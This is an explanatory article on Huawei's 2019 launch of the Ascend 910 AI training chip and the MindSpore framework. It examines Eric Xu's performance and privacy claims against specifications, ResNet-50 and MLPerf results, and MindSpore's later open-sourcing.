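# Eric Xu's 2019 launch of Huawei's Ascend 910 chip and MindSpore framework

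## What did Eric Xu launch in August 2019, and in what circumstances?

On 23 August 2019, at Huawei's base in Shenzhen, Eric Xu presented the Ascend 910, a chip for training artificial-intelligence models, and MindSpore, software for writing and training them. Three months earlier, the US Commerce Department had put Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and smartphones, on its Entity List. Organisations on the list may receive US goods and technology only under licence. Xu nevertheless told the press that the company's AI plans were on schedule, and Huawei (2019) described the chip in its press release as the most powerful AI processor in the world.

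Xu, whose Chinese name is Xu Zhijun, joined Huawei in 1993 and had run its wireless network products and its strategy and marketing, according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure*. In 2019 his title was rotating chairman, a post separate from Huawei's ordinary chairman and chief executive. The company created the post in March 2018. Three of the four vice chairmen hold it in turn for six months each, and Xu went first, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Rings Up Top-Level Management Changes* (2018). The holder heads the board and its executive committee. Yicai Global's *Huawei Switches to Rotating Chairman System With Ren Zhengfei Remaining CEO* described the holder as the company's highest-ranking leader, though Ren, Huawei's founder, kept a veto on the board. Counting six-month turns from March 2018 puts the launch in a colleague's term, so the three evidently keep the title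 between turns. Xu is now serving another term, from 1 October 2026 to the end of March 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman*.

### Training chips, frameworks and peak performance

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts each number to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large set of examples. Nearly all of this work is multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices, and a training chip is designed to do many of those multiplications at once. Running a trained network on new data, called inference, takes far less computing per example. Huawei had a smaller chip for inference, the Ascend 310.

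The Ascend 910 does its matrix arithmetic in 32 cores, whose design Huawei named Da Vinci. According to Huawei's video in *Live* (2019), a transcript of the launch broadcast, each core contains a "cube" unit that completes 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Multiplying two 16-by-16 grids of numbers takes that many multiplications (16 × 16 × 16). Each step counts as two operations, so the chip can do 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 operations per cycle. Huawei's headline figure of 256 TFLOPS, or 256 trillion floating-point operations per second, therefore implies a clock speed of just under a billion cycles per second.

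A figure of this kind is a peak rate, which the chip would reach only if every arithmetic unit were busy on every cycle. Real training is slower because the units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Throughput is the work a system completes in practice, such as the number of training images it processes per second. Xu made claims about both peak performance and throughput, and a chip can do well on one but not the other.

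The FP16 format stores each number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the scale and ten for the digits. This gives roughly three significant decimal figures, which is precise enough for neural networks to work fairly well, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement. INT8 uses eight-bit whole numbers, which are coarser still, and developers use it mainly for inference. Two TFLOPS figures are comparable only if they refer to the same format. NVIDIA's (2018) data sheet for the V100, then the company's leading data-centre chip, lists 125 TFLOPS for the specialised matrix units used in training and 15.7 TFLOPS for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

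MindSpore, the other half of the launch, is an AI framework. A developer describes a network in a modest amount of code, and the framework works out the arithmetic needed to train it and passes that to the chip. VentureBeat put MindSpore in the same class as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. Between the framework and the chip is a library of operations tuned to the hardware. Huawei's is CANN, and Nvidia's counterpart is CUDA. Writing for lay readers in China, 张, in *解局:华为发布最强算力AI处理器 昇腾910是什么大招*, likened the chip to a graphics card for a server and the framework to its operating system.

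### The plan of October 2018

Xu had announced both products ten months earlier, on 10 October 2018, at the Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai, as parts of a new AI strategy. The strategy had five parts: research, a complete range of AI products, an open ecosystem and the training of talent, AI features in existing products, and the use of AI in Huawei's own operations. The main part was the product range, which Huawei (2018) described as "full-stack, all-scenario". The company used "full-stack" to mean that it would supply every layer itself, from the Ascend chips through CANN and MindSpore up to ModelArts, a cloud service for building models. "All-scenario" meant that the range would cover public and private clouds, local "edge" computers, industrial equipment and consumer devices. According to 环球网, a Chinese news site, Xu argued for making chips because computing power had become scarce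 and expensive enough to hold back AI as a whole.

The planned Ascend 910 would be made on a 7-nanometre process and reach 256 TFLOPS at FP16, with a maximum power of 350 W. According to *Huawei Connect 2018 Day 1 Keynote Live* (2018), a transcript of the speeches, Xu promised that the chip would be available for commercial use in the second quarter of 2019, along with a cluster of 1,024 of them on Huawei's public cloud. Dang Wenshuan, Huawei's chief strategy architect, spoke after Xu and promised the complete MindSpore for early 2019.

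Huawei compared these plans with chips from two American companies. Techzine's *Huawei competes with Nvidia and Google with its own AI chips* preserves the figures:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip | Ascend 910: 256 TFLOPS | Tesla V100: 125 TFLOPS | TPU 3.0: 90 TFLOPS |
| Large system | Ascend Cluster: 256 petaflops | – | TPU 3.0 pod: up to 100 petaflops |

The V100 figure matches Nvidia's own for the 300 W version of the chip; the 250 W version reaches 112 TFLOPS. It is less clear what the Google figure refers to. Techzine complained that Huawei had not made clear what its numbers were based on or what arithmetic precision they used. The cluster figure appears to be the single-chip peak multiplied by the number of chips (1,024 times 256 TFLOPS is about 262 petaflops), which would leave out the performance lost when chips wait for one another. 环球网 also mentions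 a comparison with Nvidia's DGX-2, but that is a single server with sixteen V100s, so it is a poor comparison for a cluster of a thousand chips.

In Tractica's *Huawei Goes All-In with Full Stack AI, Competing Head-to-Head with Google*, the analyst Aditya Kaul accepted that the planned Ascend 910 would be twice as powerful as Nvidia's V100, but pointed out that Nvidia still led among the chips then available.

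### The week of the launch

The Commerce Department listed Huawei on 16 May 2019, before the chip was ready, and the effects came quickly. *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive* (Barrett, 2019) reports that Flex, a contract manufacturer, cut its production for Huawei, that Google announced an end to some Android services, and that Huawei cancelled a laptop because it could not be sure of getting the parts. American suppliers also stood to lose a great deal of revenue, and their trade association lobbied against the ban. The department issued a 90-day reprieve four days after the listing.

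The second reprieve, for another 90 days, came on Monday 19 August, four days before Xu's event. The department said it wanted to give rural American network operators time to move off Huawei equipment. The same day, it added 46 Huawei subsidiaries to the list. Barrett describes the reprieve as permission for US companies to supply Huawei with vital components, but it cannot have restored normal trade, because companies such as Google and Intel were still waiting for licences to restart business with Huawei. VentureBeat relayed a Bloomberg report from the Thursday of that week that the White House would delay its decision on those licences.

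On the Tuesday, the press reported a memo in which Ren told Huawei's staff that the company faced a "live or die moment" and that they should prepare for "battle mode". He also cast doubt on Huawei's good results for the first half of the year, when revenue had risen 23% to 401.3 billion yuan. He thought Chinese customers had probably paid promptly out of sympathy, so the cash flow made Huawei's situation look better than it was.

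Xu was much calmer on the Friday, telling reporters that Huawei expected to stay on the list for a long time and could cope. But the Ascend 910 was itself vulnerable. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip division, designed chips but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. It had also used design software from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and Xu confirmed at the launch that they could no longer work with Huawei.

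### What Xu claimed

Xu spoke for about twenty minutes and then took questions for an hour. The main claims, as Xu and the press release put them, were these:

- The Ascend 910 delivers 256 TFLOPS at FP16 and 512 trillion operations per second at INT8, which is "more computing power than any other AI processor in the world".
- It does so at a maximum power of 310 W, where the plan had allowed 350 W.
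- In a typical training run of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that the industry has long used as a speed test, the Ascend 910 with MindSpore is about two times faster than other mainstream training cards with TensorFlow.
- MindSpore will become open source in the first quarter of 2020.

The power figure was new that week. Huawei's engineers had just described the chip at Hot Chips, an annual processor design conference, and ServeTheHome reported from their talk that it ran at 350 W.

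Xu said on stage that the Ascend 910 trained at 1,803 images per second, compared with 965 for what the *Live* transcript renders as "the existing benchmark". The press release left out both figures. The first is 1.87 times the second, and 张 accordingly reported "close to" twice the speed of a single mainstream card. Xu did not name the rival card when he gave these figures. The comparison also changed both the chip and the framework, so it could not show how much of the gain came from each.

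Xu also said that everything was going to plan and that the Entity List had not affected the development or sale of Huawei's AI products. However, both products had missed their published dates. Xu launched the chip nearly eight weeks after the end of June, when it had been due for commercial use, and MindSpore missed the early 2019 date Dang had given. A delay of a couple of months is ordinary for a new processor, and Huawei disclosed nothing linking the chip's delay to the sanctions. Xu also promised a successor, the Ascend 920, and told a Dutch reporter that the restrictions would not delay it.

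Very little of the event dealt with trustworthy AI. Xu named security and trustworthiness among the aims of Huawei's research, and Huawei wrote that MindSpore had "built-in model protection technology", without explaining what it did. When a journalist in Brussels asked about the European Commission's ethics guidelines, Xu said Huawei appreciated such efforts and would follow the related guidelines. He added that societies differ over what they accept, giving the example of video surveillance, which he considered acceptable to people in Britain and China but not to Germans.

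### What customers could buy

*Huawei’s First Commercial AI Chip Doubles the Training Performance of Nvidia’s Flagship* (Cai, 2019) reported the "commercial availability" of the Ascend 910, but Huawei did not sell the chip separately. According to DCD, Xu had told journalists in October 2018 that the chips "are not for sale" and that Huawei competed with hardware and cloud providers, not chip makers. Tractica saw hints at the 2018 conference that Huawei might one day sell chips separately for edge computing. When a reporter at the 2019 launch asked whether Huawei might now do so, Xu said no. The Ascend processors would reach the market only inside accelerator cards, servers and cloud services.

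Server makers could not order bare Ascend 910 chips for their own circuit boards, as they could from an ordinary chip company. Researchers who wanted to try the chip had to get a Huawei card or machine, or rent time on a cloud service that used one. In Tan's view (2019, *Huawei steps up its AI game with the Ascend 910 AI processor*), this made Huawei a systems company rather than a component supplier.

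One reporter put the price of the V100 at about $10,000 and asked what the Ascend 910 would cost. Xu said that Huawei had not decided, but that the price would be no higher than those of rival chips. Tan noted that the company also gave no rollout plan. Asked about Britain, Xu said he hoped to offer cloud services there but had no timetable.

The cards and servers were to carry the Atlas brand, which Huawei already used for its AI hardware. The Atlas products that Xu described as widely used in August 2019 ran on the smaller Ascend 310. According to TechInsights, one group, modules with a typical power of 5.5 W or 8 W, entered production in the third quarter of 2019. These modules draw too little power to contain the Ascend 910, a 310 W training chip. Xu gave no shipping date at the launch for Atlas machines with the Ascend 910, and referred questions about new products to the next Huawei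 Connect, which was to open in Shanghai on 18 September. The range later included the Atlas 900, which Huawei's *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)* describes as a cluster of thousands of Ascend 910s with a peak of 256 to 1,024 petaflops at FP16.

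## Was the Ascend 910 more powerful and faster than Nvidia's and Google's chips?

The Ascend 910's peak performance was about twice that of Nvidia's V100 and nearly two and a half times that of Google's TPU v3. Its lead in actual training was much smaller. In published comparisons on ResNet-50, it ranged from 12% slower per chip than the V100 to almost twice as fast, mainly because the comparisons used different V100 systems.

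### The Da Vinci core

*DaVinci*, the slides for Huawei's Hot Chips talk by Liao, Tu and colleagues (2019), describes three kinds of arithmetic unit in each core. The scalar unit works on one number at a time and mostly keeps track of loops and memory addresses. The vector unit applies one operation to many numbers at once (128 at FP16). The matrix unit, or cube, multiplies two 16-by-16 grids of numbers in one clock cycle.

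The cube supplies nearly all of the chip's computing power because it needs little data for the arithmetic it does. It multiplies two 16-by-16 grids, which hold 512 numbers in total, and uses each number in 16 multiplications. A vector unit multiplying two rows needs two new numbers for every multiplication. Liao and colleagues compared a Da Vinci core with a GPU core that included Nvidia's matrix units, after scaling both to the same 12-nanometre manufacturing process. The Da Vinci core delivered 8 TFLOPS from 13.2 square millimetres and the GPU core 1.7 TFLOPS from 5.2, so Huawei's design did about 1.85 times as much arithmetic per square millimetre.

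However, the cube can only multiply matrices. The vector unit handles the other work a network does between multiplications, such as rescaling the results or replacing negative values with zero. It completes at most 256 operations per cycle, against 8,192 for the cube, so a network with a lot of this work leaves the cube idle. Huawei's engineers tried to reduce this idle time by running both units at once. Their charts of the ratio of cube time to vector time have axes that run to 60 for ResNet-50, 30 for the language model BERT and 12 for MobileNet, a small image network. ResNet-50 therefore seems to have suited the chip particularly well.

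Keeping the cube supplied with data is harder. The 32 GB of main memory sits beside the processor in the same package. Data passes from there into a 32 MB buffer that all the cores share, then into a 1 MB buffer in each core, and finally into 64 KB buffers next to the cube. Each buffer is faster than the memory before it. In Liao and colleagues' round figures, the arithmetic units could consume 2,048 terabytes per second while main memory supplies one, so a program has to reuse each number many times once it is on the chip. GPUs have caches that automatically keep recently used data close by. On the Ascend 910, as Xue, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SGEMM-cube*, the software must order every transfer itself, with no cache to compensate if the transfers are poorly planned.

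### Peak performance

TechInsights gives the clock speed as 1.0 GHz, or a billion cycles per second. At 262,144 operations per cycle, the peak is about 262 TFLOPS. Huawei's figure of 256 appears to come from rounding each core's 8.19 TFLOPS down to 8 before multiplying by the 32 cores.

| | V100 | TPU v3 | Ascend 910 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Peak, 16-bit matrix arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 125 | 105 | 256 | 312 |
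| Peak, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 15.7 | – | 2 | 19.5 |

The V100 figures are Nvidia's own. The TPU figure comes from *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020), by Google's engineers Kumar, Wang and colleagues. It is higher than the 90 TFLOPS that Huawei showed in October 2018. Google's number format, bfloat16, also takes 16 bits but uses more of them for scale and fewer for digits. The A100 figures come from *SGEMM-cube*, and the Ascend 910's 2 TFLOPS comes from *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

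Huawei's lead in peak performance per watt depends on whether the power rating is for the chip or the complete card. At 310 W, the Ascend 910 delivers 0.83 TFLOPS per watt, about twice the V100's 0.42 at 300 W. But TechInsights reports that 310 W is for the chip and that Huawei rates the complete card at 350 W, which may explain why both numbers circulated in the week of the launch. At 350 W, the Ascend 910's peak performance per watt is about 1.75 times the V100's.

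Much of the advantage came from TSMC's newer manufacturing process. Liao and colleagues' slides list 256 TFLOPS from 182.4 square millimetres at 7 nanometres for the Ascend 910, and 120 TFLOPS from 416 square millimetres at 12 nanometres for the V100. These areas evidently cover only the cores, since the slides give Huawei's whole compute die as 456 square millimetres. On those numbers the Ascend 910 had nearly five times the V100's throughput per unit of area, but only 1.85 times in the comparison at equal process, so the process contributed more than the design.

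Xu's claim covered every AI processor in the world, not just Nvidia's and Google's. In the same month, the Californian start-up Cerebras unveiled its Wafer-Scale Engine, a single processor that takes up most of a silicon wafer, from which a manufacturer would normally cut dozens of chips. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2020) reports that it has more than 400,000 cores and draws up to 20 kW, about 64 times as much as an Ascend 910. It could match the Ascend 910's 256 TFLOPS with only a sixty-fourth of the performance per watt, so it was almost certainly more powerful, and Xu's claim is reasonable only for processors of conventional size.

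Even there, the lead was short. The first Atlas cards and servers with the Ascend 910 began shipping in the first quarter of 2020, according to TechInsights, and by July Nvidia was selling the A100, whose peak performance was 22% higher. TechInsights still called the Ascend 910 impressive for a first data-centre accelerator, because it came within 20% of the A100's performance while using slightly less power.

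### The ResNet-50 claim

Huawei's claim that the Ascend 910 trained ResNet-50 about twice as fast is based on Xu's figure of 1,803 images per second, against 965 for an unnamed card running TensorFlow. *How Huawei Ascend 910 Redefines AI Training Performance*, a much later product summary by Architects' Tech Alliance, repeats the figures (with 1,802 for Huawei) and lists the comparison system as a DGX-2 with V100s. The summary is weak evidence, but the V100 is the obvious candidate because Huawei had been comparing its chip with it since 2018. Neither Huawei's statement nor the summary gives the settings, which can change the result a great deal.

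Passing an image through ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiply-adds, or 8 billion operations, and training takes about three times as many, so each training image requires about 24 billion operations. At 965 images per second, the rival card was running at roughly 23 TFLOPS. A V100 can reach only 15.7 TFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. If the card was a V100, it was almost certainly using its FP16 matrix units, so Huawei's advantage did not come from running the V100 in a slower format.

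Still, 965 images per second was slow for a V100. TechInsights found that a later Huawei result, 1,787 images per second, was only 9% better than the V100's, which implies about 1,640 images per second for Nvidia's chip. That is 70% higher than the original V100 figure, while Huawei's own result had hardly changed. The later Huawei result would still have been 1.85 times as fast as the original 965, so nearly all of the factor of two came from the slow baseline.

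Software probably accounts for most of the difference. Kharya's *NVIDIA Breaks 16 AI Performance Records in Latest MLPerf Benchmarks* reported that Nvidia's original V100 server had become up to twice as fast in less than two years through software improvements alone. Someone running TensorFlow on a V100 in August 2019 may really have seen about 965 images per second. A team using Nvidia's best-tuned software would probably have done much better, and the Ascend 910 offered that team a small gain.

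Huawei's own result also varied. MindSpore's *Benchmarks* for version 0.2 of the framework gives 1,787 images per second at a batch size of 32, meaning the chip processes 32 images before each adjustment of the network. The edition for version 0.5 gives 2,115 at a batch size of 256. Larger batches spread the fixed overhead of each step over more images, but the software had also improved, since the speed on BERT rose from 210 to 269 sentences per second with the batch size unchanged. The 2,115 figure would put Huawei 29% ahead of TechInsights' figure for the V100, but the comparison is fair only if the V100 had similar settings.

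TechInsights puts the Ascend 910 about 25% ahead of the V100 on BERT, using Huawei's figure of 210 sentences per second. It calls the network BERT-base, which has 12 layers, whereas MindSpore lists BERT-Large, which has 24. If the V100 figure was for the smaller network, Huawei's real lead was much greater than 25%, but more probably TechInsights mislabelled the network.

### Why training falls short of the peak

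By the same rough calculation, 1,803 images per second amounts to 43 TFLOPS, or 17% of the Ascend 910's peak. Nvidia's V100 has half the peak arithmetic capacity but reaches about 31% of it at 1,640 images per second.

The cube units can do far better than 17% when they only multiply large matrices. In *SGEMM-cube*, Xue and colleagues built each 32-bit matrix multiplication out of three FP16 ones and ran it on the first-generation chip. They reached 65.3 TFLOPS of 32-bit work, so the cubes were doing about 196 TFLOPS at FP16, or 77% of peak. They did this by carefully choosing how to divide the matrices into blocks and by loading one block while the chip worked on another.

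Training ResNet-50 includes a lot of work that such planning can't turn into large multiplications, and some of it is slowed by waiting for data from memory. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do on each byte it fetches to stay busy. *SGEMM-cube* puts this at about 213 for the Ascend 910 and 153 for the A100. That A100, however, has faster memory that Nvidia added later. *Latest MLPerf Results* (Russell, 2021) includes a statement from Nvidia that this memory raised the bandwidth by nearly 30%, so the A100 of 2020 needed around 200 operations per byte, almost as many as Huawei's chip.

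The contrast is sharper with the V100, which has 900 GB per second of memory bandwidth according to Nvidia's data sheet, or about 139 operations per byte. The Ascend 910 had twice the V100's peak arithmetic speed but only about a third more memory bandwidth, so any part of training limited by memory bandwidth would run at most about a third faster.

The vector units were probably a worse bottleneck. Their 2 TFLOPS of 32-bit arithmetic is about an eighth of what the V100 offers. After each layer of multiplications, ResNet-50 calculates the average and spread of the results across the batch and uses these to rescale the results. Software usually does this in 32-bit arithmetic for accuracy, and on the Ascend 910 the vector units do that work.

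In the next generation, Huawei increased vector performance far more than matrix performance. *Ascend to Science*, by Xue and colleagues, lists 9.2 TFLOPS of vector arithmetic for the redesigned 910B, more than four times the 910's figure, while the matrix peak rose only from 256 to 295 TFLOPS. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise found an extra vector unit in each core. Even so, Xue and colleagues got only 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOPS when they multiplied matrices by single rows of numbers on the 910B and its successor, the 910C, compared with 259 TFLOPS for large FP16 matrices on the 910B.

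### MLPerf

Images per second is an incomplete measure because a system can process images quickly and still learn slowly. MLPerf, a benchmark that a group of universities and companies founded in 2018, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. Entrants in its closed division must train the same reference model, while those in the open division may change it. Huawei entered clusters of 512 Ascend 910s in the v0.7 round of July 2020.

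Benchmark results against Nvidia's V100 seem to conflict. In ServeTheHome's *MLPerf 0.7 Training Results When Winners Only Apply*, Huawei's cluster of 512 Ascend 910s is about 56 times as fast as a Google Cloud system with eight V100s, but has 64 times as many chips. That would make each Ascend 910 about 12% slower than a V100. TechInsights, however, found that 512 Ascend 910s were 32% faster than a similar cluster of V100s and scored about 90% as high as 512 A100s.

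The main reason is that large clusters waste some of their computing power. Each chip trains on its own share of the images, and after every step the chips must combine their adjustments over the network before any can continue. Adding chips also enlarges the total batch, so the model gets fewer adjustments from each pass through the data and needs more passes. To train ResNet-50 to the same accuracy, Kumar and colleagues needed 44 passes with about 4,000 images per step and 88 with about 64,000.

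Nvidia's own training times show how much speed each chip can lose in a large cluster. Nvidia lists 5.30 hours per accelerator for ResNet-50 and 0.76 minutes for its fastest run, which is about 420 times faster. The cluster had more than 2,000 A100s. Even if the run used only half of them, each chip ran at less than half the speed it could reach in a small system.

ServeTheHome compared a cluster that had these losses with a single server that largely avoided them, and warned that the difference in size made the results hard to compare. Its numbers are compatible with TechInsights'. If 512 Ascend chips were 56 times as fast as eight V100s and 1.32 times as fast as 512 V100s, then 512 V100s were about 42 times as fast as eight. With 64 times as many chips, the speed per chip was about a third lower.

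Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Ampere A100 GPU Is Unstoppable, Breaks 16 AI Performance Records* that Nvidia's own per-chip comparison placed the Ascend 910 below the V100. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the rest of Nvidia's results, in which the A100 was at least 50% faster than the V100 on every test. A chip with 90% of the A100's score should then beat the V100 by about 35%, very close to TechInsights' figure. The comparison at equal cluster size is more reliable, and it puts Huawei about a third ahead on this one network.

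In Nvidia's comparison, Google's TPU v3 was 20% faster than the V100 in one test and 10% slower in another. The Ascend 910 was therefore probably somewhat faster than the TPU v3 on ResNet-50, though by much less than the ratio of their peak speeds. Google compensated by using more chips. With 4,096 TPU v3s, the largest machine in the round, it trained four of the benchmark's networks in 16 to 28 seconds each. It also entered its next chip, the unreleased TPU v4, and ServeTheHome judged 256 of those roughly equal to 512 Ascend 910s.

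All six of Huawei's entries were for ResNet-50, one of eight tests, whereas Nvidia entered every test. Entrants choose which results to submit, so the lack of Huawei entries for the other seven does not prove that the chip did badly on them. But ResNet-50 is an easy case for spreading work over many chips. MindSpore's figures show sixteen Ascend 910s training it at 94% to 96% of the ideal speed. On Wide & Deep, a recommendation model, 32 chips reached only 20% of the ideal speed with one way of dividing the work, about six times as fast as one chip.

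Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and Peking University submitted Ascend 910 results for ResNet-50 and BERT in the v1.0 round of June 2021, according to Russell. They used MindSpore on clusters of 128, 256 and 1,024 chips, part of a machine with 4,096. In the same round, Nvidia claimed the per-chip record on all eight tests among commercially available products. This time Kharya, who directed Nvidia's data-centre product management, explained that the company had compared each rival system with an Nvidia system of about the same size, because speed does not increase in proportion to the number of chips.

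## Did MindSpore become what Xu promised?

Huawei published MindSpore's source code on 28 March 2020, three days before Xu's deadline, and developers have since trained very large models with it. At the launch, Huawei did not give the details needed to check its claim about shorter code, and its privacy claim was wrong as worded. MindSpore also faces competition on Huawei's own chips, because Huawei now helps developers use PyTorch on them.

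### From a developer's code to the chip

A developer writes a network in Python as a calculation that ends in a measure of error. To reduce the error, the computer needs the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each adjustable number, or weight, changed slightly. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a single weight w, and the error is the squared difference from the right answer y, or (wx − y)². The derivative of the error with respect to w is 2x(wx − y). With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5, the error is 1 and the derivative is 4, so lowering w slightly will reduce the error.

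Nobody could write out such formulas for millions of weights. In automatic differentiation, a framework instead has a rule for the derivative of each basic operation and combines these derivatives by the chain rule, working backwards from the error, according to Huawei's slides for the CAPP Workshop (2022). PyTorch normally records the operations anew during every run. MindSpore translates the Python code, including loops and conditions, into a graph of operations before training starts, and builds the gradient calculation once. According to *A Brief Introduction to Automatic Differentiation for Machine Learning* (2021), this allows software to optimise the whole calculation in advance. However, the code must follow stricter rules, so MindSpore also has a mode that runs operations one at a time, and developers can compile only the functions they choose.

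The compiler must next turn the graph into instructions for a particular chip. *Auto-Parallelizing Large Models with Rhino* (2023) describes the usual method, in which the compiler rewrites the graph in a form that suits any hardware, simplifies it, and then translates it for the target chip. One important simplification is merging operations. If a program adds a number to every entry in a grid and then replaces the negative entries with zero, running the two operations separately means reading and writing the grid twice, while a merged operation does it once. That mattered on the Ascend 910, which could do matrix arithmetic far faster than its memory could easily supply the data. According to MindSpore's design overview, the framework can also put the whole graph on the chip and run several training steps there before returning a result to the host computer.

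Large models need many chips. The simplest way to divide the work is to give every chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the data, but this fails when the model is too big for one chip's memory. The developer must then split individual matrices between chips, or give each chip a different group of layers. MindSpore can search for a good combination of these methods, weighing computing time against the time chips spend exchanging data. If one operation leaves its results divided in a way that the next can't use, MindSpore adds the necessary data exchange. In principle, the developer only has to change one line of settings.

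### Why Huawei wrote its own framework

A framework offers many operations, and someone has to write a fast version of each for every type of chip. In 2019, TensorFlow and PyTorch had these for Nvidia's GPUs but not for the newly launched Ascend 910. Both frameworks were open source, so Huawei could have added Ascend versions to them, and it later did for PyTorch.

MindSpore's *Technical White Paper* gives a technical reason for building a new framework. TensorFlow built its graph before running it, which made it fast but awkward to use, while PyTorch ran each operation immediately, which made it easy to debug but slower. MindSpore was meant to be both fast and easy to use. This was a reasonable aim in 2018, but its rivals pursued it too. TensorFlow 2.0, released about five weeks after Xu's launch, ran operations immediately by default and let developers compile selected functions. PyTorch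 added a new compiler in 2023.

Control was probably the more lasting reason. With its own framework, Huawei could design the software and the chip together without waiting for Google or Facebook to accept its changes. The US restrictions strengthened that motive but can't have created it, since Huawei announced MindSpore seven months before the Entity List decision. Chinese officials came to share the interest. The *White Paper on AI Framework Development* (2022), from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, stressed the importance of frameworks and discussed MindSpore in detail alongside PaddlePaddle, from the Chinese search company Baidu.

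### The 2020 release

Huawei's *MindSpore Officially Goes Open Source* (2020) announced the framework's release on Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code. The code was also on GitHub, Gitee's American counterpart. SiliconANGLE's *Huawei open-sources AI framework MindSpore to rival Google's TensorFlow* (2020) named Imperial College London, Peking University and the University of Edinburgh among its development partners. The licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Xu therefore kept his promise to open-source MindSpore on time and in full. The promise did not cover CANN, the layer below MindSpore, which Huawei did not commit to opening until 2025.

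The early release worked only with Python 3.7 or later, according to Techzine's *Huawei makes MindSpore AI framework open source*, and came with MindInsight, a separate tool for debugging and tuning. Huawei announced version 1.0 on 25 September 2020, according to an abstract on the website of LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris.

Huawei had also said at the launch that MindSpore supported GPUs and CPUs as well as Ascend chips. *MindSpore And Cloud Native Ecosystem* (Huang and Liu, 2020) listed ready-made packages of version 0.1.0-alpha for CPUs and for two versions of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, so this support existed from the start. However, its demonstration only trained LeNet, a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, on one machine. People with Nvidia GPUs could try MindSpore, but they had little evidence that it would run as fast as the framework they already used,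 because the speed tests published for its early versions covered only the Ascend 910.

### Less code and faster development

Huawei claimed that MindSpore needed 20% fewer lines of "core code" than leading frameworks for a typical language-processing network, and raised developers' efficiency by at least 50%. The company did not name the network or the other frameworks, define core code, or say how it measured efficiency, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. VentureBeat reported the second figure differently, as an average gain of 50% that resulted from the shorter code.

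Shorter code could not explain the whole gain. If developers wrote lines at a constant rate, a program with 20% fewer lines would take 20% less time, raising output per hour by 25%. The rest would have to come from something else, such as easier debugging. Automatic splitting across chips is the most plausible source of a large saving, because code that splits the work is slow to write by hand and easy to get wrong. But a developer who starts from a published PyTorch model has hardly any code to write, and moving to MindSpore adds work.

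### Do gradients protect private data?

In its launch statement, Huawei said that MindSpore "only deals with gradient and model information that has already been processed", and that this kept users' data private. Taken literally, the first claim can't be true, because software that trains networks has to read the training data. MindSpore has a component, MindData, for loading and preparing that data.

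Huawei was probably thinking of training across several devices. A later edition of MindSpore's design overview lists federated learning among the framework's functions. In federated learning, each phone or hospital trains on its own data and sends only gradients or an updated model to a central server. The raw data stays where it is, but the gradients can reveal it.

In the simplest case, a layer calculates each output as yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, where x is the private input and W and b are adjustable. For a single training example, the gradient for Wᵢⱼ equals the gradient for bᵢ multiplied by xⱼ. Anyone who receives both gradients can divide the first by the second to get xⱼ exactly, provided the gradient for bᵢ isn't zero.

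Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, published online two months before Xu's launch, that an attacker can go much further. The attacker starts with a random input and label, calculates the resulting gradients, and keeps adjusting the input and label until those gradients match the ones the victim shared. By then the attacker's input closely resembles the victim's. The method recovered small images almost pixel by pixel, as well as pieces of text. The tests favoured the attacker, using batches of no more than eight images and networks modified to use smooth functions. Large batches and detailed images make the attack harder, but they don't guarantee privacy.

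There are several defences. A device can add random noise to its gradients or send only the largest ones, though too much of either makes the model less accurate. With secure aggregation, the server can compute only the sum of many users' gradients, not any one person's. Differential privacy limits how much each example can affect the result and adds a calculated amount of noise, which gives a mathematical bound on what an attacker can learn. Huawei named none of these in its statement. It mentioned an unspecified "model protection technology", but the only privacy mechanism it described was keeping data on the device.

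### Large models trained with MindSpore

MindSpore's best results have been with very large models. In 2021 Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and their partners used it to train PanGu-α, a Chinese language model, on 2,048 Ascend 910s. The model had 200 billion weights, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3, and the team used MindSpore's automatic splitting to spread it across the chips. Huawei followed in 2023 with PanGu-Σ, which had 1.085 trillion weights and trained for more than 100 days on 512 Ascend 910s. In January 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator it had trained with MindSpore on later Ascend hardware.

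These projects are good evidence that MindSpore works and that a Chinese developer can train a large model without an American framework or chip. They are weaker evidence that MindSpore is popular, because Huawei built or supported all three. GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported in February Huawei's headline figure of four million Ascend developers, along with more than 3,000 software partners. Ascend developers include people who use PyTorch, so MindSpore could have far fewer users.

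### PyTorch and the opening of CANN

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023. In the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Fred Li, who leads a Huawei open-source team, called Ascend "the first additional platform in PyTorch". Li said Huawei was still working towards native support, so that developers would have the same experience on any chip. For now, an add-on called torch_npu translates PyTorch's operations into CANN's.

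In a larger change, Huawei announced on 5 August 2025 that it would open the CANN software itself. Xu (2025) explained the decision the following month in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, saying that Huawei's customers had raised many problems with Ascend after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models openly. Huawei concluded that it would make its money from AI hardware, so it had less reason to keep the software to itself.

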